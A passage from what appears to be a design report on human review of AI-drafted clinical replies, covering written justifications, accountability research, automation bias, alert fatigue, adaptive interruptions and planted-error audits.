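People can write specific questions without knowing where the error is, and can choose ones that the reviewer must look outside the draft to answer. For a reply about symptoms, the reviewer could be asked which symptoms the suggested cause doesn't explain. For a prescription, the doctor could be asked to enter the dose shown in the patient's record, and for vaccination advice, the date of the current guideline.

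These questions may also distract reviewers from other errors, as highlights can. A doctor who has just confirmed the dose may overlook a warning about an allergy. As with highlights, an evaluator can measure this by planting some errors that the questions don't cover.

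## Requiring a written justification for approval

When a reviewer answers a question about a draft, nobody else can judge how carefully she did it unless the software keeps her answer. A written justification leaves a record. She has to state why the draft is fit to use, and a colleague or an inspector may later read what she wrote. Organisations use the word "justification" for four quite different requirements:

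| Requirement | Example for a reply about a vomiting child | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box attestation | "I have reviewed this reply and it is accurate" | That she ticked the box |
| Reason from a list | "Consistent with the patient's message" | How often she picks each reason |
| Free text | "Typical viral symptoms, advice is fine" | Whether the text fits this draft at all |
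| Reason tied to evidence | "Parent says he is keeping water down, so care at home is safe" | Whether the parent's message says so |

An attestation may settle who takes the blame, but a reviewer can tick it without reading the draft. A list of preset reasons saves typing and makes the reasons easy to count, but it also gives a hurried reviewer stock phrases she would otherwise have to invent. Only a justification that must cite a specific fact requires her to write something that someone else can look up.

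### Writing a reason and expecting to answer for it

A written justification could improve a review in two ways. Putting a reason into words may make the reviewer think, because it is hard to turn a vague sense that the draft looks fine into a sentence about this patient. Expecting someone to read the reason may also make her look for objections before others raise them. Private notes require writing but have no other reader, while a warning that a manager may ask about any draft makes the reviewer expect scrutiny without requiring her to write anything.

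Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how expecting to answer to someone changes what people write. They asked 325 people for their thoughts on four political issues, such as the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other participant's views, while the rest knew the person was liberal or conservative. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half afterwards.

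The researchers scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A one-sided argument scored 1, and one that recognised two competing considerations scored 3.

| Expected listener | Wrote before taking a position | Wrote after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to talk to a stranger whose views they didn't know wrote the most complex thoughts, but only if they wrote before taking a position. Among people who had already taken a position, those who expected a conversation defended what they had just said, and their written thoughts were simpler and more one-sided than those of people who expected no conversation.

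Every participant wrote something, so the differences within each column come from the listener they expected, and the experiment can't show whether writing by itself helps. The people in the right-hand column knew about the conversation from the start, so telling reviewers in advance that they will have to explain themselves may not be enough to keep them from giving defensive reasons.

A justification box usually appears when the reviewer presses "approve", so she writes after she has made up her mind. Software could instead open the box beside the draft while she is still reading and keep the approve button inactive until she has written in it. She might still decide before writing, but the interface would no longer force her to.

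These were opinions without a right answer, and complex reasoning can be inaccurate. A reviewer could write a balanced paragraph about a reply and still miss a wrong dose in it. Even the best group also averaged only about 2 on a seven-point scale.

### Who reads the reasons

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review concluded accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend their past words or actions. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

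Reviewers at work usually know their manager and soon learn which reasons she accepts. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory experiments deliberately hid what the evaluators considered a good procedure, so participants had to reason in a way that anyone might find defensible. When people know the expected procedure, they may simply say they followed it. Tetlock and colleagues saw a related effect in 1989, when people who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions shifted the opinions they gave towards those of a listener whose politics they knew. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which accountability could lead advertising professionals to emphasise information acceptable to their colleagues over the most accurate information. A reviewer whose manager cares mainly about clearing the queue has good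 reason to write a short, confident approval.

Accountability can still help professionals. Accountable Governance describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Those held accountable recalled the information more accurately and did not give extra weight to whatever they had read last. Both would help someone compare a letter with a long patient record.

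An organisation also has to decide what reviewers will answer for: how they checked the draft (process accountability) or whether it turned out to be right (outcome accountability). Patil and colleagues report that process accountability has usually done better in experiments, for example by making people search for information more thoroughly, although they suspect that part of its advantage came from friendlier treatment. Many experiments gave people accountable for their process an interview about their reasoning, while those accountable for outcomes often received only a bonus for good results. The wording of the request may matter for the same reason, since "help us to understand how you checked this" sounds curious while "justify your approval" sounds like an accusation.

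Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. They add that pressure may shift people's response bias without improving their sensitivity, so reviewers may flag more text if they expect blame for missed errors, or less if they expect blame for delays. They also cite experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by irrelevant details, so reviewers could end up focusing on minor punctuation.

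### Accountability when the advice comes from a machine

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Few seem to have involved automation, since Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability among people working with automated systems.

One of those two is an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) with simulated flight tasks. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in the experiment who were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more and showed less automation bias. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still presents this kind of accountability as a remedy.

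In a related experiment with this kind of flight task (Skitka, *Automation*), 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Six times, its recommendation contradicted the other instruments. These students knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not, yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. The experiment did not vary accountability, but it shows that a check in this kind of task takes one glance at the same screen. A reviewer of an AI draft may have to read several pages of a patient's record, so a little extra motivation might achieve less.

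Professional pilots responded differently from the students in the 2000 experiment. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights with automated aids, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Those who said afterwards that they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among both students and pilots. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so the pattern doesn't show that an organisation can produce careful checking by demanding reasons.

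In another small experiment, 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The task is closer to those in the X-ray and mammogram experiments than to reviewing a letter.

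### The personnel-selection experiment

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether people check an AI system's recommendations more carefully when they expect to explain their choices. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The ratings contained three deliberate errors per job. Two applicants had good ratings but did not meet an essential requirement, and one had a poor rating because the software had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

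All participants received basic instructions, and one group received nothing more. The researchers warned a second group that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. They told a third group that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and obliged them to verify the ratings, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

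| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People who expected to explain themselves did not check the ratings significantly more than people with basic instructions, according to the software's records of their clicks and time, and they did not choose better applicants. However, they agreed more strongly with the statement that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible.

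The warning about errors worked somewhat better. That group opened significantly more detail pages for the first job and spent more time on the transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations for the second. But they spent less time than the control group on the main applicant pages for both jobs, and they did not choose better applicants.

The experiment could have missed a useful effect of responsibility. For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the change in detail pages opened runs from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, so responsibility could have increased the number as much as the warning did. The task was also too easy to show much improvement, since every group already chose more than four of the five right applicants. And people in experiments expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt accountable too.

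The evidence for requiring a written justification is indirect. None of the experiments described here compared the catch rate of reviewers who had to write reasons for approving AI drafts with that of reviewers who wrote none. *Check the box!* did not test a tick-box, despite its title, and its participants wrote no justifications because the researchers never asked the questions they had promised.

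### Reasons in medical ordering

For years, hospitals and clinics have required doctors to justify their own orders, though not their approval of AI drafts. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, report a randomized trial in 47 American practices. One measure they tested was "accountable justification". When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, the software asked for a written reason, which would appear in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record would show that she had given no justification. If she cancelled the order, she didn't have to write anything.

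Over 18 months, antibiotic prescribing for infections that don't call for antibiotics fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in the practices with accountable justification, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The reduction was 7.0 percentage points larger with accountable justification (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

This is a large effect in real clinics, but doctors had to write a justification only when they wanted to do something that guidelines had already identified as wrong. The requirement could therefore have discouraged them even if writing made nobody think. AI drafts are usually right, so requiring a reason for every approval would discourage reviewers from approving hundreds of sound drafts as well as the few faulty ones.

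When doctors must often justify overriding alerts about dangerous drug combinations, the reasons they record can be missing or unhelpful. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle and colleagues, 2007) examined overrides at hospitals for American veterans. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, yet 53% of the recorded responses were "no reason provided". The researchers rated only 20% of the reasons for these overrides as useful to someone verifying the order. A common reason was that the patient was already taking the combination, which may be valid but can also become something doctors type from habit. A missing reason does not prove that the decision was bad, because many alerts concern risks the doctor has already considered.

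### When only rejection needs a reason

Drug alerts require people who disagree with the software to give a reason. Similarly, many screens for reviewing AI output let reviewers accept it with one click but open a form if they reject it. The form collects useful information about the AI's mistakes, but it also makes accepting the output less work than rejecting it.

The effort model from the discussion of explanations can put invented numbers on this. Suppose a reviewer suspects an error. Correcting the passage takes her two minutes and always fixes it, an error that gets through costs her 20 minutes later, and writing a reason takes one minute. She saves time by making the correction when:

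chance of an error > (2 + minutes for a correction reason − minutes for an approval reason) ÷ 20

| Reason required for | She corrects if the chance of an error is above | Reasons per 1,000 drafts, if she approves 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0 |
| Rejections and corrections only | 15% | 50 |
| Approvals only | 5% | 950 |
| Both | 10% | 1,000 |

If the reviewer has to give a reason only when she disagrees, she lets more of her doubts pass. If she has to give one only when she approves, she lets fewer pass, but she might make needless changes because altering a word would spare her the form. Requiring a reason for both restores the original balance between the two choices, but writing reasons for 1,000 drafts would take almost 17 hours. These figures cover only time, not any thinking that writing prompts or any reluctance to sign a claim that could turn out to be false.

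The two requirements also collect different information. Developers can learn where the AI goes wrong from reasons for rejection, but these don't cover the errors that reviewers missed, because those drafts were approved. Reasons for approval can show what a reviewer believed when she let an error through. For letters, the distinction between approval and rejection is less clear than it appears in the table, since reviewers often change a few words and then send the result. A designer should require a reason for the version that is sent, whether or not the reviewer edited it, so that reviewers can't avoid the requirement by making a small edit.

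The amount of explanation each choice requires may also affect who seems to be making the decision. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that decision support systems can erode accountability if they weaken users' sense of responsibility. If reviewers must write a paragraph to disagree with the software but can agree without explanation, the screen presents the software's answer as the normal decision. Asking for the same short evidence either way would avoid that impression.

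### An empty and a checkable reason for the same draft

Take the reply that blames a stomach virus and recommends fluids and rest. This time, the parent writes that the child, who is six, has vomited since yesterday, keeps asking for water and has wet the bed twice this week. A doctor in a hurry might approve the reply with this reason:

> Reviewed. Symptoms and advice are consistent. Appropriate for home care.

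The justification sounds professional and would fit hundreds of other replies. A colleague who reads it learns only that the doctor approved the draft. The doctor could have written it without opening the parent's message.

A checkable justification would ask her to fill in three lines:

- **Symptoms in the message:** vomiting since yesterday, very thirsty, wet the bed twice.
- **Symptoms the suggested cause doesn't explain:** bed-wetting. A child who is losing fluid should pass less urine.
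- **When the draft tells the parent to seek urgent care:** it doesn't.

The doctor was trying to explain why the draft was safe, but she has written down two reasons not to approve it. The combination of thirst and frequent urination should make her think of ketoacidosis. Even if it doesn't, the third line shows that the reply lacks a warning.

A checkable reason can still be wrong. She might write that vomiting explains the thirst and overlook the bed-wetting. But a colleague could spot the omission by comparing her first line with the parent's message, which the empty reason would not allow. The three lines also take longer to write and read, and they suit only this type of message. A reply about a repeat prescription would need the dose and the date of the last blood test instead.

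Software can shorten the work by letting the reviewer click on the line of the source that supports her reason. She should find the line herself. If the software selects it in advance, she only confirms a link the AI made, and the record looks the same whether or not she read the line.

### Finding reasons that reviewers did not think about

Reviewers who have to write hundreds of reasons will look for shortcuts, such as reusing a stock phrase, pasting a sentence from the draft, or asking a language model to write the reason. Counting repeated reasons and text copied from the draft will find some of this. A reviewer who gives the same reason for 300 drafts, or whose reasons repeat the draft word for word, has probably stopped writing a reason for each case. A minimum length would not help, because a long stock phrase is as easy to paste as a short one.

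A matching test can detect vaguer stock phrases. An auditor removes the names from ten drafts and the ten reasons for approving them, shuffles the reasons, and asks a colleague to match each reason to its draft. Guessing would get one match right on average. If the colleague does little better, the reasons contain almost nothing about the drafts.

Reasons written by an AI would pass that test easily, since a model can mention details from any draft. Seeded errors are a stronger test because the auditor knows which reasons must be false. Suppose an office plants 40 drafts in which the dose contradicts the patient's record, and reviewers approve 24 of them unchanged. An auditor sorts the reasons for those 24 approvals:

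| Reason given for approving a wrong dose | Approvals | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| States that the dose matches the record | 14 | The reviewer misread the record, or did not open it |
| Stock phrase | 7 | The requirement prompted no visible check |
| Describes a sound check of something else | 3 | The reviewer checked, but not the dose |

The reasons in the first row are the most harmful because they would reassure anyone who read them. In this invented office, the justification requirement has produced 14 false records of a check. To find out whether a model wrote them, the auditor can look for a reason that repeats a planted mistake in detail, such as a calculation that starts from the wrong weight, because a model that has seen only the draft cannot notice that the draft conflicts with the record.

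The planted errors should vary. If they always involve doses, reviewers will learn that auditors look at doses and will mention the dose in every justification. The audit should also check for needless changes to drafts that were already correct.

Even when reviewers' justifications are specific and truthful, testing whether the requirement helps them catch errors takes a comparison group. Careful reviewers write better reasons and probably catch more errors, whether or not anyone makes them write. An evaluator could randomly assign reviewers to approve drafts with no justification, with free text, or with a reason tied to evidence, and tell all of them that a colleague will discuss some of their decisions with them. If the groups catch equally many errors, writing a justification has added nothing beyond the effect of expecting that discussion.

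## Deciding how often to interrupt the reviewer

Writing a reason, answering a question and waiting for a draft all take time, and reviewers spend most of that time on drafts with nothing wrong in them. Designers call these deliberate obstacles friction. An office that has chosen one kind of friction still has to decide when to use it. It could interrupt reviewers on every draft, on a random sample, on drafts where an error would do great harm, on drafts that software flags as uncertain, or when a reviewer seems too trusting.

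### The time spent for each error avoided

Suppose a screen makes the reviewer wait 30 seconds for each of the same 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty, and the wait lowers overreliance from 64% to 48%, as the forcing designs did in the meal-planning experiment. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from a laboratory task with short answers and are averages across three designs, only one of which was a 30-second wait.

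Waiting for every draft takes 8.3 hours. Reviewers accept 8 fewer faulty drafts (50 × 16%), so each error avoided costs about 62 minutes. In general:

minutes per error avoided = minutes per interruption ÷ (share of interrupted drafts that are faulty × fall in overreliance)

| Drafts interrupted | Faulty drafts among them | Waiting time | Fewer faulty drafts accepted | Minutes per error avoided |
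|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 8.3 hours | 8 | 62 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 1.7 hours | 1.6 | 62 |
| 100 high-stakes drafts, with errors as common as elsewhere | 5 | 0.8 hours | 0.8 | 62 |
| 200 flagged drafts that hold 60% of the errors | 30 | 1.7 hours | 4.8 | 21 |

Interrupting a random sample of drafts takes less total time than interrupting every draft, but it stops no more errors per hour. Interrupting only on flagged drafts cuts the time per error stopped to a third, because 15% of flagged drafts are faulty, compared with 5% of all drafts. However, the other 20 faulty drafts get no extra check. Extending the wait to the 800 unflagged drafts would take another 6.7 hours and stop 3.2 more errors, or 125 minutes per error. That is still worthwhile if an escaped error wastes 10 hours, as in the estimate for financial briefs, but not if it wastes one.

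Selective interruption should also spoil fewer sound drafts. At the rates from the meal-planning experiment, interrupting everything would spoil about 48, and interrupting only the flagged ones would spoil about 8 or 9. An uncaught error would then have to do only about 1.8 times as much harm as a spoilt draft to justify the measure, down from about six times. (The earlier estimate of five times used the rise in right answers, which was slightly larger than the fall in overreliance.)

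These gains disappear if reviewers check less carefully when they aren't interrupted. If overreliance on the 20 unflagged faulty drafts rose from 64% to 88%, reviewers would accept 4.8 more of them, which would exactly cancel the benefit.

Software can interrupt based on stakes, regardless of how uncertain the model is, such as whenever a draft contains a dose or answers a message about chest pain. Catching each error takes no less reviewing time than in other drafts, but each error avoided matters more. An office can combine both criteria by multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it would do. A dose with a 2% chance of an error that would waste 300 minutes (6 minutes on average) should come before a greeting with a 15% chance of one that would waste 10 minutes (1.5 minutes on average).

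### Habituation and alert fatigue

A wait probably works less well on the thousandth draft than on the first, and the calculation doesn't account for this. People respond less to a repeated stimulus, which psychologists call habituation, and the best evidence for its effect on warnings comes from computer security.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three working weeks. Each day the students chose three apps from a list, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them on the four. Just over a third of the screens included a dangerous permission.

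At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same screen design rejected 55%. A second group saw a screen that kept changing, with new colours, symbols and animations, and its rate fell only to 76%. Students responded somewhat better after at least a day without warnings, but not enough to stop the decline.

The task resembles approving drafts in that the students had to read every screen to find the occasional item they should refuse. They saw about 71 screens in three weeks, fewer than five a day. A doctor who reviews 50 drafts a day and is interrupted on each would reach that number in a day and a half. Even the flag in the example, which interrupts one draft in five, would stop her ten times a day.

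Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Reviewers can draw the same conclusion, since they rarely learn about the errors they let through. Brain scans and eye tracking in a separate five-day experiment by Vance and colleagues did show attention to repeated warnings falling, though at 260 warnings a day.

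Interruptions may stay effective for longer if they make people interact with the part of the screen that changes. In an online experiment, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (*Harder to Ignore?*, 2014) repeatedly showed people the same pop-up, then changed a line of text in it. With an ordinary pop-up, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. With two designs that forced people to interact with the line, more repetition did not reduce the share. Asking a doctor to type in the dose from the patient's record uses the same principle. However, the experiment tested repetition within a task, not over weeks of work.

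Unimportant interruptions can also make important ones less effective. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent, routine notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to obey it. The researchers attribute this to people treating similar-looking messages alike, rather than to tiredness. An office should therefore count every pop-up its reviewers see, including those from other software, and make the review step look different from them.

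A related problem in hospitals is alert fatigue, in which staff who see many irrelevant warnings stop responding properly to the relevant ones. Prescribers at American veterans' hospitals often gave no reason when they overrode drug alerts, which is consistent with alert fatigue. But we can't tell from a count of override reasons whether the same prescribers had once been more careful.

None of the experiments on AI review described here lasted long enough to show whether an intervention's effect wears off, and researchers tested the adaptive designs below in single sessions. The antibiotic trial, which did not involve AI, found a large effect over 18 months, but it interrupted doctors only when they ordered a drug that was often unnecessary. This is some evidence that rare, well-targeted interruptions can keep working.

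### Friction that depends on the person's skill

Software can also choose when to interrupt based on the person rather than the draft. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 people answer 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer. For about half of them, the software asked for a second click on any topic where they had beaten the model in a five-question quiz. It displayed a message that compared their estimated score with the model's and asked whether they really wanted to see the model's prediction.

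People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues describe this as reducing overreliance, but they recorded only final answers, so they could not tell whether people had accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers. Some participants said they had clicked to see the model's answer out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

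Participants also looked at fewer answers in biology, where nobody had done well enough in the quiz to receive the extra step. Reading that the model was weak at mathematics may have made them doubt it in every subject, or the comparison may have made them more confident in themselves. In an office, adding an extra step to one type of letter could change how reviewers treat the others, for better or worse.

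Five questions are too few to judge a person's skill. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least four out of five, and would then seem better than a model that is right 70% of the time. The paper's printed formula also reverses the comparison between person and model, so a developer who copied it would interrupt people on the topics where the model is better than they are.

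The experiment controlled access to an answer, but a reviewer's draft normally already exists. The closest equivalent is to keep drafts closed by default for the kinds of message she answers well herself. This doesn't help with the kinds she answers badly, where she is least able to notice an error.

### Interrupting when trust is high

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the help according to how much people trusted the AI at that moment. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For each problem, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

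Doctors' trust in the AI in one round predicted their behaviour in the next. When they initially disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they did not switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. An interruption that adds doubt would therefore help when the AI is wrong and do harm when it is right.

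The researchers tested two interventions for moments when a person's trust was above 8. The first was a counter-explanation, a short text on why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing it only at these moments increased accuracy and reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Showing it every time generally helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations. The second was a ten-second pause before people could give their final answer to a science question. It also reduced overreliance, but no group had a pause on every question, so the experiment does not show that timing the pauses by trust made them more effective.

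The researchers used a real language model instead of the simulated AI, and gave people a counter-explanation when their trust was high and a supporting explanation when it was below 5.

| Science questions, with a real language model | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right answers rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
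| Final answer right, when trust was above 8 or below 5 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These percentages cover only questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed, and each group had 30 people. The comparison is also not fully randomised. An intervention can change how much people trust the AI later, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people.

An office would find the trigger hard to build. Reviewers are unlikely to rate their trust after every letter, and Srinivasan and Thomason had little success estimating it from the record of right and wrong answers. Their methods scored 0.5 or less at finding moments of high or low trust, on a scale (F1) where 1 means finding all of them with no false alarms. Their simulated AI was also wrong about three times in ten, which kept trust moving up and down. If 95% of an office's drafts are sound, most reviewers'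 trust may stay above 8, and the software would interrupt almost every draft.

Planted errors are a more direct signal because they show which reviewers the AI misleads. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a Harvard system that used probe questions in this way and intervened more with people who seemed likely to overrely on the AI. The office would need time to collect enough results, though, because a reviewer who catches four of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

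### Letting software learn when to help

A designer can also leave the choice to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from past results which action works best in each situation. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) applied it to a task of choosing between two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. The software could show the AI's recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone, a button that revealed both, or nothing.

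To gather data, the researchers gave 142 people a mixture of the four kinds of help. The software then worked out which kind had led to the most right answers in each of 64 situations, defined by the topic, the person's need for cognition, two measures of their knowledge, and whether the AI was right. Each person answered 24 questions with help, which makes 3,408 answers for 256 combinations of situation and help, or about 13 for each.

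In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the learned policy led to significantly better decisions than showing the recommendation and explanation every time. In the larger one, it also beat a random mixture of the four kinds of help, so variety alone does not explain the gain. Some groups outperformed the AI. For example, people with low need for cognition got 77% right in the larger experiment, while the AI got 73%.

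The policy achieved this mainly by hiding the AI's advice when it was wrong, which was possible only because the researchers had given it data on which advice was wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Office software would rely on an uncertainty estimate instead, so it would sometimes hide good drafts and show bad ones. The experiments therefore indicate how much a perfect trigger could achieve.

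The researchers also trained a policy to improve people's own skill. It worked better than the accuracy policy only for people with low need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment. In the larger one, people in this group who always saw an explanation without a recommendation learned more than those who saw both, but they also overrelied more. An office can't assume that the design that best helps its reviewers learn will also catch the most errors.

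### Who tolerates interruptions and who gains least

The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may be more willing to tolerate friction, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort. This is his opinion, not a measurement, but consumers clearly can leave more easily. A doctor has to keep using a tool her clinic has bought, so she may resist by ignoring the drafts or rushing through the added step. Professionals' continued use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that they accept the friction.

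Rules can also keep friction in place even if it doesn't make reviewers check. According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Buçinca thinks many policies, including the European Union's AI Act, implicitly assume that a human decision-maker will reduce an AI system's errors. A clinic could satisfy such a rule with a step that its doctors click through without checking the AI's output.

In their two 2024 experiments, Buçinca and colleagues did not find that people enjoyed the task significantly less with adaptive help than with constant recommendations.

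Optional help is likely to do least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI's advice was behind a button, participants with low need for cognition opened it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those with high need for cognition. By leaving it closed, the first group avoided wrong advice but also missed right advice. For reviewers like these, a button that opens the source may be little better than no source, so a high-stakes check should show the relevant line of the record without requiring a click.

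Even a well-timed pause does little for reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise an error. The software could send their drafts to a colleague instead.

### Trial, monitoring and withdrawal

An office can introduce friction in stages and decide beforehand what would make it stop.

1. Before changing the screen, plant errors to measure the catch rate and the false-correction rate. Record how long reviews take.
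2. Randomly assign reviewers, not drafts, to the new screen. The drop in clicks on biology questions suggests that a reviewer interrupted on some drafts may also change how she treats the others, which would blur a comparison between drafts.
3. Run the trial for well over three weeks, since the app-store warnings lost much of their effect in that time. Compare the first and last weeks separately, because an average over the whole trial could hide a decline.
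4. Launch the version with the lowest cost per error avoided, provided that it doesn't leave the most dangerous errors unchecked. Keep a small, randomly chosen group of reviewers on the old screen, and swap its members every few months.
5. Continue to plant errors in both interrupted and uninterrupted drafts. By the earlier calculation, telling a catch rate of 60% from one of 40% takes about 97 planted errors per group, so a small office may need several months for each check.

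The software's logs can give an earlier warning that the step has become routine, but each sign also has a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept as soon as the timer ends | They finished checking during the wait | See whether they opened or scrolled through the source |
| Answers to a question become identical | The drafts are alike | Ask a colleague to match answers to drafts |
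| Interruptions lead to fewer corrections | The AI has improved | Test the catch rate with planted errors |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors in uninterrupted drafts | Those errors are harder | Compare with reviewers on the old screen |

If the signs persist, the office can interrupt fewer drafts, or replace a passive wait with a task that depends on the draft. A new colour scheme may help for a while, but the students who saw changing warnings also became less careful. A break from the interruptions may restore some of their effect.

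When none of this helps, the office should remove the step. In the illustration, if a wait that once lowered overreliance by 16 percentage points now lowers it by five, each error avoided takes 200 minutes of waiting instead of 62, and reviewers still wait 8.3 hours per 1,000 drafts. Before removing the step for everyone, the office can switch it off for a random half of the reviewers who have it and keep planting errors. If their catch rate falls, the step was still helping them catch errors, even though they seemed to be going through it out of habit.
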